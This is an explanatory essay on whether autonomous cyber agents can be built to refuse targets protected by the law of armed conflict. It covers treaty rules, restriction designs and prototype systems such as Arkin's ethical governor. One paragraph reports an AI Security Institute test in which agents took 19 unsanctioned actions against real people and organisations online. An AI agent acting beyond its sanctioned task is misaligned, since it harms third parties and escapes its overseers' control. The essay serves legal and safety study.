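# Can autonomous cyber agents be built to refuse legally protected targets?

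## What the law protects and what an autonomous cyber agent is

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. It forbids attacks on hospitals and, with narrow exceptions, on dams, nuclear power stations and the supplies that civilians need to survive. States wrote most of these rules with shells and aircraft in mind, but the rules also cover operations through computer networks. Some of those operations now rely on software that chooses its own steps. Whether developers can build such software to refuse targets the law protects is both a legal and an engineering question.

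Suppose two states are at war, and one sends a software agent into the other's military supply network to disable the servers that schedule deliveries to the front. The agent moves from machine to machine and reaches a server that holds patient records. The server may belong to a civilian hospital, a military field hospital, an army personnel office that keeps soldiers' medical files, or a company that rents computing space to all of them. No human is watching. Lawyers have worked out in some detail the rules that determine whether the attacking state may disable the server, but whether the agent stops depends on how its developers built it.

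### When the law applies and whom it binds

IHL applies only in armed conflict. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, explains in *Cyber Warfare* that most of the intrusions, thefts and extortion in the news fall outside it. A gang that locks a hospital's computers for ransom in peacetime commits a crime, but IHL does not apply.

According to the ICRC's *When Does International Humanitarian Law Apply to the Use of Information and Communications Technologies?* (2023), IHL applies to a cyber operation that a state carries out alongside ordinary military operations in an existing conflict. If a cyber operation is the only hostile act between two states, experts generally agree that it starts an armed conflict when its effects resemble those of a physical attack, such as setting an industrial plant on fire and killing people. The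 law is unsettled when the operation disrupts infrastructure without physical damage. For IHL to apply to a conflict between a state and an organised armed group, the violence must also reach a certain intensity, and the ICRC thinks cyber operations alone are unlikely to reach it.

An agent cannot determine from inside a network whether an armed conflict exists, because that is a legal assessment of facts outside the network. Its operators would have to supply the answer before they launch it.

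The most important treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocol I of 1977. Practically every state is a party to the Conventions, the fourth of which protects civilians and civilian hospitals. Additional Protocol I contains the detailed rules on choosing targets in conflicts between states. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey are not parties either. The American Branch of the International Law Association (2016) dates the US decision against ratification to 1986. One US concern was that the Protocol might give some non-state groups the same combatant privileges as regular armed forces.

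A state that has not joined the Protocol is still bound by the Geneva Conventions and by customary law, the rules that bind states because they generally follow them and accept them as law. Joining the Protocol therefore makes little difference to the legal protection of hospitals. In *Protection of Medical Personnel, Units and Transports During Armed Conflict* (2025), the ICRC treats the duty to respect and protect medical services as customary law that binds states and armed groups in every kind of armed conflict.

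The difference is considerable for dams and nuclear power stations. Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Dams* (2022) that the Protocol's special rule on dams binds a party only when its enemy is also a party. An American ally that has ratified the Protocol would therefore owe Iran, which has not, only the looser customary rules. The United States has long opposed the special rule. In 1987 Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, explained that the US military wanted to keep the option of striking parts of an enemy's power grid, including nuclear and hydroelectric stations, and the Defense Department's law of war manual still takes that position. A single list of forbidden targets installed in every agent would thus be stricter than the law for some users, though they could still adopt it as policy, as Schmitt notes of the dam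 rule.

### The protected classes

A protected object is anything that IHL forbids attacking, either because it is civilian or because a special rule covers it. The main classes are these ("AP I" stands for Additional Protocol I):

| Class | Articles | Core of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian objects | AP I, Art. 52 | No attack on anything that is not a military objective |
| Medical units | Fourth Geneva Convention, Art. 18 (civilian hospitals); AP I, Art. 12 | Respect and protect at all times; no attack |
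| Objects indispensable to survival, such as food, crops, livestock and drinking water installations | AP I, Art. 54 | No attacking, destroying, removing or disabling them in order to deny people their sustenance |
| Dams, dykes and nuclear electrical generating stations | AP I, Art. 56 | No attack that may release dangerous forces and so cause severe civilian losses |
| Cultural property: monuments, works of art and places of worship that form part of a people's heritage | AP I, Art. 53 | No act of hostility against it, and no use of it to support the military effort |

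The first row, general protection, covers every object that is not a military objective. Under the two-part test restated in *Frequently asked questions* (2026), the ICRC's guide to military AI, a military objective must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A civilian bakery may become a military objective the day an army moves its headquarters in.

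The other rows give special protection, meaning stricter rules for named classes. Dams are one such class. US Navy aircraft struck the Hwachon dam in Korea in 1951 because North Korean forces could release its water to block the advance of United Nations troops. Under the general rules, a commander may attack such a dam if the expected civilian harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. Article 56 prohibits the attack, however great the advantage, if it may release the water and cause severe losses among civilians, unless the dam has lost its protection under conditions the article lists. The class is narrow, so a chemical plant whose destruction would poison a town falls under the general rules only. Several states tried without success to add oil storage when the Protocol was drafted.

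Under Article 8 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, medical units can be military or civilian, and they include blood transfusion centres, medical depots and pharmaceutical stores as well as hospitals. Article 12 extends its protection to a civilian unit only if the unit belongs to a party to the conflict or has the required official authorisation. So the field hospital in the opening case has special protection, the army personnel office probably does not, and a private clinic's status may depend on a document that is not on the network. Without that document, the clinic would still be a civilian object under Article 52.

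The duty towards medical units also covers more than attacks. On the ICRC's reading, a party to a conflict may not unduly interfere with a hospital's work, whether the interference kills someone or only slows that work down. Encrypting, deleting or altering patient data breaks the rule. Lawyers still dispute which cyber operations count as "attacks" in the legal sense, and a software restriction that covered only destructive acts would leave out much of the protection hospitals are owed.

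Protected objects keep their protection even when they are unmarked. Under the Protocol, parties may notify each other of where their medical units are, and they may mark dams and nuclear stations with three bright orange circles, but a missing notice or sign does not relieve anyone of the duty to protect them. An agent that finds no mark on a server therefore learns very little about whether the server is protected. The same would be true if the server lacked the digital emblem, a machine-readable counterpart of the red cross now in development.

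Many targets in a network serve both soldiers and civilians. Lawyers call such a power grid or data centre a dual-use object, but the law classes it as a military objective if its military use meets the two-part test and as civilian otherwise. In *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026), the ICRC insists that even when the object is a military objective, an attacker must assess all reasonably foreseeable effects on civilians, including indirect ones, and must call off the attack if the harm to civilians would be excessive. If the server in the opening case is in a commercial data centre that also runs army logistics, the attacker must include the hospital's loss of its records in that assessment.

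Article 57 of the Protocol sets out how attackers must apply these prohibitions, through what are known as precautions in attack. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection. They must choose means and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimize it. If it becomes apparent during the operation that the target is protected, or that the civilian harm will be excessive, someone must cancel or suspend the attack. This last duty is the difficult one for autonomous software, because planners can verify a target before launch, but once the agent is inside the network, it may be the only means of detecting that the facts have changed.

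The ICRC holds that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions on the use of force. A "refusal" here is only a technical event in which the agent declines or halts an action because a restriction applies. It may help a commander meet the duties of Article 57, but it does not transfer them to the agent.

### What an autonomous cyber agent is

An autonomous cyber agent is software that carries out tasks through computer networks without real-time human control. People set its goal and decide whether to launch it, but no one directs or approves each step. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and the older examples have little or none.

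Some agents follow fixed instructions of the form "if this condition holds, do A; otherwise do B". Stuxnet, the malware that reached an Iranian uranium enrichment plant in 2009, is largely of this kind. Its developers had to foresee every situation in which it should act, and a reviewer with the code can in principle determine what it will do in each. But such an agent has no instructions for situations its developers didn't foresee, such as finding a hospital's server on a supply network.

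Other agents adapt to what they find. An early one was Mayhem, which won a 2016 contest run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. It found and repaired software flaws on its own, and it exploited flaws in its rivals' systems. Because they adapt, such agents are useful in networks their builders have never seen, but their behaviour is also harder to predict.

Most current interest concerns agents built on language models. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text until it can continue a given text plausibly, then trained further to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. By itself, the model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a second program gives it a goal, runs the commands it writes and feeds the results back to it as new text until the task ends or a limit stops the loop. In the opening case, the model might receive a list of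 file names from the server and then write its next command. That command would depend on the model's training, its instructions and the text it had received, rather than on a rule a programmer wrote for that situation, so a slightly different list could lead to a different command.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, finds that current models can carry out increasingly complex chains of attack on their own. AISI also estimates the length of the security tasks that leading models complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured against human experts. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months three months earlier, and by May newer models had exceeded the projections again. The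 ICRC reports that state operators are integrating AI into their cyber operations, including during armed conflicts. This does not show that fully autonomous agents are fighting wars, since a human operator may still direct each step.

An agent can be skilled at breaking into systems without staying within its limits. On 28 July 2026 AISI discovered that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. In 10 of the test's 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned actions, 19 in total. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had switched off some of the safeguards built in by the models' developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how well restrictions hold, but better evidence that a capable agent may go well outside its task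 if nobody has specified its limits.

### Where a restriction can sit

A restriction is any limit, in an agent or its surrounding software, that stops the agent from acting against a class of targets. Developers can build one into the model's behaviour by training it on examples until it tends to decline certain requests, much as public chatbots decline to help with weapons. Such a restriction can in principle cover cases that nobody listed, such as a server recognisable as medical only by the wording of its files. But it is a tendency, and nobody can inspect it directly as they could a line of code.

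Builders can also leave the model as it is and put the limit in the program that runs its commands. The simplest version is an exclusion list of addresses, and the program blocks any action against them, whatever the model has written. A more complex version is a target check, which examines the available evidence about a system before each action and blocks the action if the system looks protected. An exclusion list is easy to inspect, but it depends on accurate information, and hospitals move their systems, rent new ones and share them. A target check can respond to what the agent encounters, but it has to interpret that evidence.

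The remaining place is human authorisation, where the agent halts at set points until a person approves the next step. This leaves the judgement that Article 57 calls for to someone who can exercise it. But an agent inside an isolated military network may be unable to contact its operator, and a person who must approve hundreds of steps an hour is unlikely to examine each one. A commander can instead approve a list of targets before launch, which works as long as the facts on the list stay true.

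An agent can easily combine these arrangements. In the opening case, an exclusion list might fail because the hospital had moved its records a week earlier. A target check might then flag the patient database, and the agent might wait for a human to decide.

### Two kinds of error

A restriction can fail in two ways. The agent can fail to recognise a protected object and so not refuse, which is a missed protected system, or it can refuse a target that the operator may lawfully attack, which is a false refusal. Disabling the server is a miss if the server belongs to the hospital, and halting is a false refusal if it belongs to the army's supply command, which also stores some medical files there.

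A target check in effect estimates the probability that a system is protected, and refuses to attack if that probability is above some threshold. For a given quality of evidence, lowering the threshold protects more hospitals but also blocks more attacks on lawful targets. The share of refusals that are mistaken depends heavily on how rare protected systems are. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent meets 1,000 servers, of which 20 belong to hospitals and 980 are lawful targets, and that its check is right 95 per cent of the time on both. It will correctly refuse to attack 19 hospital servers and miss one, but it will also refuse to attack 49 lawful targets, so about seven in ten of its refusals will be mistaken.

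A false refusal breaks no rule of IHL, because none obliges a state to attack anything, whereas a miss can do exactly the harm that the rules exist to prevent. Even a miss does not automatically violate Article 57, which requires everything feasible, not perfect knowledge. False refusals can still endanger civilians, however, which is a reason not to set the threshold for refusal very low. The ICRC acknowledges that cyber operations can let a belligerent achieve its aims without necessarily harming civilians or damaging buildings. If an agent wrongly refuses to switch off a military server, the commander may instead bomb the building that houses it, which would endanger people who live nearby.

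## Legal analysis: which rules a machine could check

How often a target check errs depends partly on the rule it applies. Some rules depend on what a system is, and an agent may find evidence of that on the system itself. Others depend on how the enemy is currently using the system, whether someone has sent a warning, or how much civilian harm a commander may accept for a given military gain. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian on why this is a problem for programmers. A learning system needs precisely labelled examples, but the law uses imprecise terms, perhaps deliberately, to leave room for context and expert judgement.

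### Medical units

The rule on hospitals and other medical units comes closest to a flat prohibition. The duty to "respect and protect" them prohibits undue interference as well as attack, and the ICRC reads it as covering deliberate disruption of a unit's medical communications. An agent therefore only has to establish that a server belongs to a medical unit, without working out how much harm its next command would do there. Whether interference is "undue" can be disputed, for example when an agent passes through a hospital's network without affecting its work, but developers could avoid the dispute by keeping the agent out of such networks.

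Refusing to act meets only half of the duty toward medical facilities. A party that learns of a serious cyber threat to a medical facility, and has the power to address it, must also take feasible steps to protect the facility. If the agent finds another group's malware on the hospital's server, a restriction that only blocks the agent's actions won't address the malware. A human would have to receive the information and act on it.

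The rule also has an exception. A medical unit loses its protection if it is used outside its humanitarian function to commit acts harmful to the enemy. The ICRC gives the cyber example of using a hospital's computers to launch offensive operations against the enemy's networks. Even then, protection ends only after the other side has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the hospital has ignored it.

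A program might flag many facts about a hospital that don't affect its legal protection. Under Article 13 of Additional Protocol I, a civilian medical unit keeps its protection even if it has armed guards, its staff carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, or it treats soldiers. So if an agent finds a roster of military sentries or a ward list that names soldiers, neither makes the hospital a target.

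To apply the exception, an agent would have to know that a harmful act took place and that the hospital was responsible. Hostile traffic from a hospital's address does not prove the hospital's responsibility, because an outsider may have taken over the machine. *International Humanitarian Law and the Conduct of Cyber Hostilities* (Schmitt, 2022) lists spoofing and false flags among the reasons cyber attacks are hard to attribute. The agent would also have to know whether its own side had sent a warning, how long the hospital had to comply and whether it did. Commanders may have that information, but the agent will not find it on the hospital's network. Even after protection ends, the attacker must observe proportionality and take precautions.

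Developers could leave the exception out of the agent and let a named human lift the restriction for a particular hospital. Such an agent would be stricter than the law, but it would give up little military advantage if hospitals rarely lose their protection. In *Attacks on the medical mission*, Maon (2026) sees a need, after a decade of attacks on hospitals, to resist "permissive interpretations" of exceptions that the law keeps very narrow. This is another reason to keep the exception out of software.

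### Dams, nuclear power stations and survival supplies

Dams and nuclear power stations are large, few and fixed, so listing them is practical. But Article 56 forbids only attacks that may cause a deadly release of water or radiation. Interfering with a nuclear reactor's cooling might come under the article, but deleting files in the station's payroll office would not. To apply the rule as written, an agent would have to predict the physical consequences of its commands. A list of only dams and stations would also be incomplete, because the article covers other military objectives at or near them if attacking those objectives could cause such a release.

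A dam or dyke loses its protection only if someone uses it for something other than its normal function and that use gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations. A nuclear power station loses its protection only if it supplies electricity in regular, significant and direct support of military operations. In both cases, the attack must also be the only feasible way to end that support, and the attacker must still take all practical precautions against a release of dangerous forces.

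An agent might learn from a station's records that the station regularly supplies power to a naval base. It could not determine from those records whether the support was "significant", for which the treaty sets no figure. It would be even less able to establish that an attack was the only way to end the supply, because that depends on what else the attacking forces could do, such as disabling the line from the station to the base. The article binds only between states that have joined the Protocol, so the agent's operators would also have to tell it which version of the law applied. An agent that always refused to attack such stations would be much easier to build than one that applied the rule accurately.

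For objects that civilians need to survive, the main difficulty is determining the purpose of an attack. Article 54 protects these objects only against acts meant to deny people their sustenance, but an agent can send the same command to the same pump for different reasons. The command is unlawful under Article 54 if the agent's operators want to deprive a town of drinking water, while other conditions apply if they want to cut off the water that cools a military data centre. The agent can identify the purpose only if its instructions state it truthfully.

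The article exempts supplies that feed only the enemy's armed forces. It also exempts objects that directly support military action in some other way, unless the operation could be expected to leave civilians so short of food or water that they starve or have to move. A warehouse's delivery records might show that every shipment goes to a barracks, but those records alone can hardly prove that no civilian depends on the stock. Forecasting hunger requires knowing what supplies exist across the whole region. These are practical questions, because the ICRC reports that cyber operations in recent conflicts have disrupted water supplies and targeted food production and storage.

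### Civilian objects that become targets

Most systems that an agent encounters will belong to none of these classes, and their status can change within hours. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper on weapons that select and strike targets without human intervention, distinguishes two kinds of military objectives. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature. Other objects become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use. A civilian vehicle used to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only during that use. Status based on purpose is even harder to determine because it depends on what the enemy intends to do with the object.

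A similar difference exists in networks. A military radar's control software will keep serving the military, while a rented server may run army logistics in the morning and a shop's website in the afternoon. A program might recognise the radar software from stable technical features. It would need current evidence of how the server is being used, and also a reason to think that disabling the server now would bring a definite military advantage.

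States also disagree about what the test covers. Schmitt reports that the United States is one of the few that treat "war-sustaining" objects, such as oil exports that fund an enemy's war effort, as military objectives. Developers in two allied countries could therefore follow their own governments' views of the law and still give their agents opposite instructions about the same oil terminal.

Article 52 of the Protocol sets a default for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt whether such an object is making an effective contribution to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. This is the easiest rule on ordinary civilian objects to turn into code, since it amounts to an instruction to refuse when in doubt.

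The treaty sets no numerical threshold for doubt. Suppose an agent estimates an 80 per cent probability that a school's server is relaying artillery orders. The treaty does not settle whether the remaining 20 per cent is doubt in the legal sense. Under the ICRC's formula, the attacker must assess whether, in the particular situation, there are sufficient indicators to warrant an attack. A developer who sets the threshold at 95 per cent has made a policy choice that the treaty neither requires nor forbids.

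The presumption also applies only to doubt about how someone is using an object that is normally civilian. If an agent cannot tell what kind of server it has found, its operators have to rely instead on the general duty to do everything feasible to verify the target.

### What counts as an attack, and whether data is an object

Many rules on ordinary civilian objects apply only to "attacks", which Article 49 of the Protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary. Schmitt finds wide agreement that a cyber operation is an attack if it directly or foreseeably causes death, injury or physical damage. Cutting power during a winter storm counts as an attack if people could die from the loss of heating. States disagree about whether an operation that only stops something from working is an attack.

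Israel holds that loss of function without physical damage is not enough. Germany includes harmful effects on communication and information systems, and on the information in them, even without physical damage. France includes operations that stop equipment from providing its service, but counts temporary or reversible effects only if the other side must act to restore the system, for instance by reinstalling a network. New Zealand and the ICRC also include loss of function. In the *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, the experts could agree to include it only where the loss is permanent.

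Suppose an agent could take a civilian news website offline either by flooding it with traffic for a day or by wiping the server's software. Under the Israeli reading, neither is an attack. Under the French reading, wiping the software is an attack because the owner must reinstall it, but a flood that ends by itself apparently is not. Under the German reading, both probably are. What the agent should refuse therefore depends on which government's reading its developers adopted.

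Schmitt argues that the term must at least include significant interference with function, and predicts that states will abandon the narrow reading as their societies depend more on networks. States have not yet settled the matter, and in July 2026 the ICRC was still calling on them to focus on non-physical damage and digital data. In *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment*, Bobenrieth sees an opportunity to refine the US military's understanding of the attack threshold, and also points to overlooked rules on destruction and seizure.

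States and experts disagree about whether data is an "object", which matters when an operation deletes or alters civilian records. If it is, erasing a country's pension records may be an unlawful attack on a civilian object, and losing them as a side effect of another attack counts as civilian damage. If it is not, the rules on attacks cover only the harm that losing the records causes to people and things. Most of the Tallinn experts concluded that existing law does not treat data as an object, and Israel limits the term to tangible things. France considers that the principle of distinction protects civilian content data, such as banking and medical records. Malik's *Cyber operations and international law* supports the wider reading and warns that states may increasingly target government datasets such as tax, electoral and social security records.

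Neither dispute matters much for medical systems, because on the ICRC's reading the duty to respect them covers both lesser interference and tampering with patient data. In its July 2026 statement, the ICRC cites this duty as an example of a limit that states are coming to understand in the same way. The rule on survival supplies also covers more than attacks, since it forbids making those supplies useless. Developers can therefore write restrictions for hospitals and waterworks before states agree on the definitions, but for a news website, a tax office or a port's booking system they have to choose a side in the disputes.

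They could also adopt a policy stricter than the law. For example, Schmitt suggests that states refrain from cyber operations that target civilian infrastructure or data and significantly interfere with essential civilian functions or services. An agent that followed this policy would not need a definition of "attack" or "object", but it would need to recognise which services are essential and how much interference is significant.

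### A substation that powers a radar and a hospital

Suppose an electricity substation supplies both an air-defence radar and a hospital through the same equipment. The attacker wants the radar off while its aircraft cross the area tonight, and an agent has reached the substation's control network.

A list of hospitals, dams and nuclear power stations would not stop the agent, because the substation is none of these. The substation is also probably a military objective. It contributes to military action by powering the radar, and switching it off tonight offers a definite advantage if the radar has no generator of its own. According to Schmitt, the prevailing view is that any military use, however slight, makes a dual-use object a military objective, except for any parts that are easily separable. If the list included every substation, the agent would refuse even when an outage would be lawful.

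The strict rule on hospitals does not settle the matter either, because the hospital is not the target. Its loss of power would be a side effect of an attack on something else, and lawyers assess such side effects under the rule of proportionality. This rule forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. In the ICRC's view, that harm includes foreseeable indirect harm, however distant or delayed.

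To estimate that harm, the agent would need to know how many patients depend on electrical equipment, whether the hospital's generators work, how long their fuel will last and what else in the town would stop working. Little of this information is likely to be on the substation's control network. Schmitt notes that attackers struggle to map the consequences of a cyber attack because they lack the technology or the enemy has masked its systems. The agent would also need to know how much military advantage disabling the radar would bring tonight, which depends on how many aircraft are coming, whether other radars cover the same sky and whether the mission is still going ahead.

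Even with complete information, a machine would still have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, which have no common measure. Suppose the hospital's generators can run for 24 hours. A reversible two-hour outage would probably do little harm, but damage to a transformer that takes three weeks to replace could kill patients long after the radar had ceased to matter. Both attacks have the same target, so a list of targets cannot distinguish between them. If the generators failed during the last power cut, even a two-hour outage might cause excessive harm, and reasonable commanders could disagree about whether it would.

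The dispute over "attack" affects this case too. If the generators start and the two-hour outage hurts nobody and breaks nothing, the Israeli reading would not class it as an attack, and the proportionality rule would not apply. Schmitt points out that where the rule does apply, it is currently understood to count only death, injury and damage. A day of cancelled appointments that injured no one would not count.

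Precautions also require comparing an attack with the other means available. If the attacker could disable the radar through its own network and leave the hospital's supply alone, that would be the better option under Article 57. Schmitt adds that a force must use a cyber capability instead of a bomb if it would achieve the same effect without the risk to civilians and with no military disadvantage. A blanket refusal to target substations would remove that option.

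Software could still help. If planners gave the agent an accurate map of which substations supply which hospitals, it could check whether an outage would reach a hospital and, if so, halt and refer the decision to a human. That person would still have to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

### Whether the law requires human judgement

Lawyers disagree about whether a machine could ever make that judgement instead. The ICRC holds that a machine could not. In a 2025 paper, it accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but insists that humans must assess the specific context to determine whether an attack is lawful and whether the machine's processes are good enough for that attack. It bases this partly on the wording of Article 57, which addresses some duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

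According to the paper, someone who activates a weapon that selects its own targets does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, and so must be satisfied in advance that every possible strike would be lawful. That is possible only with tight limits on the targets, the area and the duration. The ICRC wants a treaty that would allow such weapons to strike only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians. It does not accept advance instructions as sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel or suspend an attack continues while the attack is under way. It also thinks that no one can lawfully use a weapon whose output its users cannot understand, predict or explain. The paper's examples are mines, missile defences and loitering munitions rather than cyber agents. These requirements would still be hard to meet for an agent built on a language model,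 because a small change in the text it reads may change its next command.

Jensen rejects the premise and argues that the legal question is whether a weapon can select and attack targets in compliance with the law, whatever the amount of human control. States have not agreed that the law requires human judgement when a weapon selects and attacks a target. Germany and Greece support a degree of human control, while the US Defense Department's general counsel argued in 2019 that human control is not in itself an aim of treaties on the law of war. Jensen also denies that autonomy leaves nobody accountable, because the people who "plan or decide" include the commanders who send the weapon into battle. Human attackers already rely on other people's assessments, as when a pilot in bad weather bombs a target without having seen or verified it. Jensen concludes that the standard should be the best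 possible application of the rules, even if a machine achieves it.

For current agents, Jensen's and the ICRC's positions lead to similar results. Jensen agrees that states may not use a system that cannot apply distinction, proportionality and precautions, and wrote in 2020 on the assumption that machines lacked human-like judgement. Under either position, states may not use an agent that cannot weigh the hospital against the radar. But if an agent could be shown to make such judgements better than commanders do, Jensen would let it make them, while the ICRC would still require a human.

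Schmitt and the ICRC also disagree about speed. Schmitt expects armed forces to treat human involvement as infeasible when it would make them too slow to exploit an opportunity or stop an attack. The ICRC holds that the speed of an autonomous weapon does not excuse its user from precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If a slower means of attack would let a human step in and spare civilians, the attacker may have to choose it.

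In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, Margulies (2020) would accept autonomous agents under certain conditions, while acknowledging that they lack contextual judgement and can respond arbitrarily to small changes in their input. States would have to map the adversary's network beforehand, monitor the agent with other systems, repair damage where feasible and review the agent's performance regularly. Margulies considers these measures sufficient to satisfy the duty to take precautions in attack. The ICRC, however, holds that technical features alone do not satisfy that duty.

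Between these positions, a narrow class of operations could be lawful without supervision. The target would have to be a military system that planners had validated beforehand, that the agent could identify from technical data and that had no connection to civilian infrastructure. Its surroundings would have to be static enough for planners to be certain that no civilians would be harmed. The agent would have to behave predictably and abort in case of doubt. A radar's isolated control network might qualify, but the substation and a server in a shared data centre would not. Since civilian and military users share so much infrastructure, most operations would still need a human who could intervene during the operation. A restriction on protected targets would also be least useful within this class, because planners would already have ruled out the presence of protected systems.

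Any of these approaches requires some record of what the human decided before launch. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Tan, 2026) identifies the relevant property as the share of the operative decisions that a person fixes when configuring the system. It finds that existing technical instruments for governing AI do not log or report this share. The paper addresses when civilians who deploy such agents lose their protection from attack, but a commander's choice of targets raises the same issue.

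A machine's power to refuse is less controversial than its power to attack. The ICRC wants humans to be able to stop an attack, and its position doesn't prevent the machine from stopping one too. The risk is that people will infer too much when the machine doesn't refuse. Margulies describes automation bias, the tendency to exaggerate the accuracy of technology. In the substation case, a commander might treat the agent's failure to halt as legal clearance, even though the agent had only checked the target against a list of hospitals and had not estimated how long the power would be out.

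## Design proposals: weapons that spare protected objects

Engineers were trying to build the law of war into weapons well before autonomous cyber agents became a concern, and most published designs are for armed robots, drones and missiles. The designs differ mainly in how much legal judgement they leave to the machine.

### The ethical governor

Around 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two colleagues built a prototype of an "ethical governor" with funding from the US Army Research Office. They named it after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines running at a safe speed. The governor is software that sits between a robot's control program and its weapons. Every lethal action the program proposes has to pass through the governor, which can block or modify it.

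The governor first turns data from sensors, maps and mission orders into simple statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility". It then compares these statements with two sets of written rules, prohibitions and obligations. Prohibitions come from the law of war and the mission orders, and any one that applies blocks the attack. Obligations, such as an order to attack enemy convoys, come from the mission orders alone, and the robot may fire only if at least one applies.

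An attack that passes both sets must also pass a proportionality test. The governor searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that would destroy the target with acceptable harm to civilians. A table sets the acceptable harm for each of five levels of military necessity, from no collateral damage at the lowest to a great deal at the highest. The builders, rather than the prototype, therefore weighed harm against advantage when they set the table's values in advance, and they described those values as hypothetical.

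The governor was tested only in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected weapon release points that would have damaged the hospital and found one that spared both buildings, though the strike might have killed the people in the taxi.

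In both scenarios the simulation supplied the facts. Arkin's team called it a major assumption that a robot could tell one kind of target from another and estimate its own uncertainty. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that this is the fundamental problem. Even humans find it very hard to tell fighters from civilians when the fighters wear no uniform, and the governor cannot apply any rule correctly until something has correctly classified the people in front of it. The prototype is good evidence that software can apply written rules to facts it already has. For the server in the opening case, "do not attack medical units" would be easy to add to the governor's rules, but establishing that the server belonged to a medical unit would be hard.

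### Minimally just AI

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a much less demanding design, minimally just AI (MinAI), which deals only with what a weapon must not attack. They contrast it with Arkin's governor, which they describe as the most advanced attempt at a "maximally just" weapon, one that reasons about everything it may or must attack. Under MinAI, humans choose the target and order the strike in the usual way. The weapon examines the target area, and if it unexpectedly detects a protected symbol, a protected site or a sign of surrender, it does not carry out the order and follows a preset failsafe instead.

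This is easier than full legal judgement because the weapon only has to recognise that something protected is there. A weapon that chose its own targets would also have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, which MinAI never does. If MinAI fails to recognise a hospital, the strike goes ahead on a human's order, as it would have without the software. However, MinAI covers fewer cases. It would not have helped in the substation case, because there was no red cross there to detect.

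Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, set out the possible errors in a table of eight outcomes, which depend on whether the target is protected, whether the operator believes it is, and whether the machine classifies it as protected. Since either the operator or the machine can stop the strike, the machine changes the outcome in only two cases. It can stop a strike on a protected object that the operator failed to recognise, or stop a lawful strike that the operator had judged correctly.

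They base the case for such a safety net on past strikes. They cite an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which civilians were killed or injured, which found that human error caused the vast majority. US forces hit a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, and the Saudi-led coalition hit hospitals in Yemen, although the hospitals had reported their locations, displayed a red crescent and were on no-strike lists. Most of the Yemen attacks on hospitals were short-notice strikes. The usual planning checks, including the no-strike list, are poorly suited to such strikes, but a check inside the weapon would run even when planning was rushed.

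Some of the technology for such weapons exists. Devitt and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf object detector on video of a mobile military hospital, and it marked the red crosses on tents and trucks. In early trials, two Australian companies also tested whether software could recognise surrender, such as a person holding a white flag or people with raised hands standing apart from a rifle. These examples show that such recognition can work, but not how often it would miss a cross at night or in dust. Some misses are predictable, because many military aircraft use infrared sensors, which may not distinguish a coloured marking at all. *A next generation protective emblem*, by Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, proposes an emblem that sensors could detect at several frequencies.

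The idea has not become standard practice. *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, an April 2026 Just Security article, criticises AI targeting algorithms for failing to recognise protected emblems. It lists Israel's April 2024 attack on a visibly marked aid convoy among recent strikes.

### Objections to minimally just AI

An enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition depot, and a weapon with MinAI would spare it. Galliott and Scholz reply that such deception is already unlawful and that attackers can check suspicious sites with the Red Cross. They also point out that the weapon reacts only to unexpected protected objects, so if planners know that the depot's cross is false, they can plan the strike to account for it. This answers the objection but weakens the protection, because the weapon will also strike a real hospital if planners wrongly conclude that its cross is false.

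An enemy could also alter an object's appearance so that software misreads it while humans notice nothing. Researchers had shown this with road signs, although a second team found that a different kind of software read the same signs correctly every time. Galliott and Scholz concluded that it was hard to imagine a trick that would work in all conditions outside the laboratory, and they called for open code and image collections so that others could look for weaknesses. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) still count altered road signs among the known weaknesses of such systems.

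Their reply on physical attacks is weaker. They argue that a target that shoots at the weapon's sensor in self-defence is not behaving like a humanitarian object, so the weapon does not need MinAI. But a civilian hospital may have armed guards without losing its protection, and soldiers nearby may be the ones shooting.

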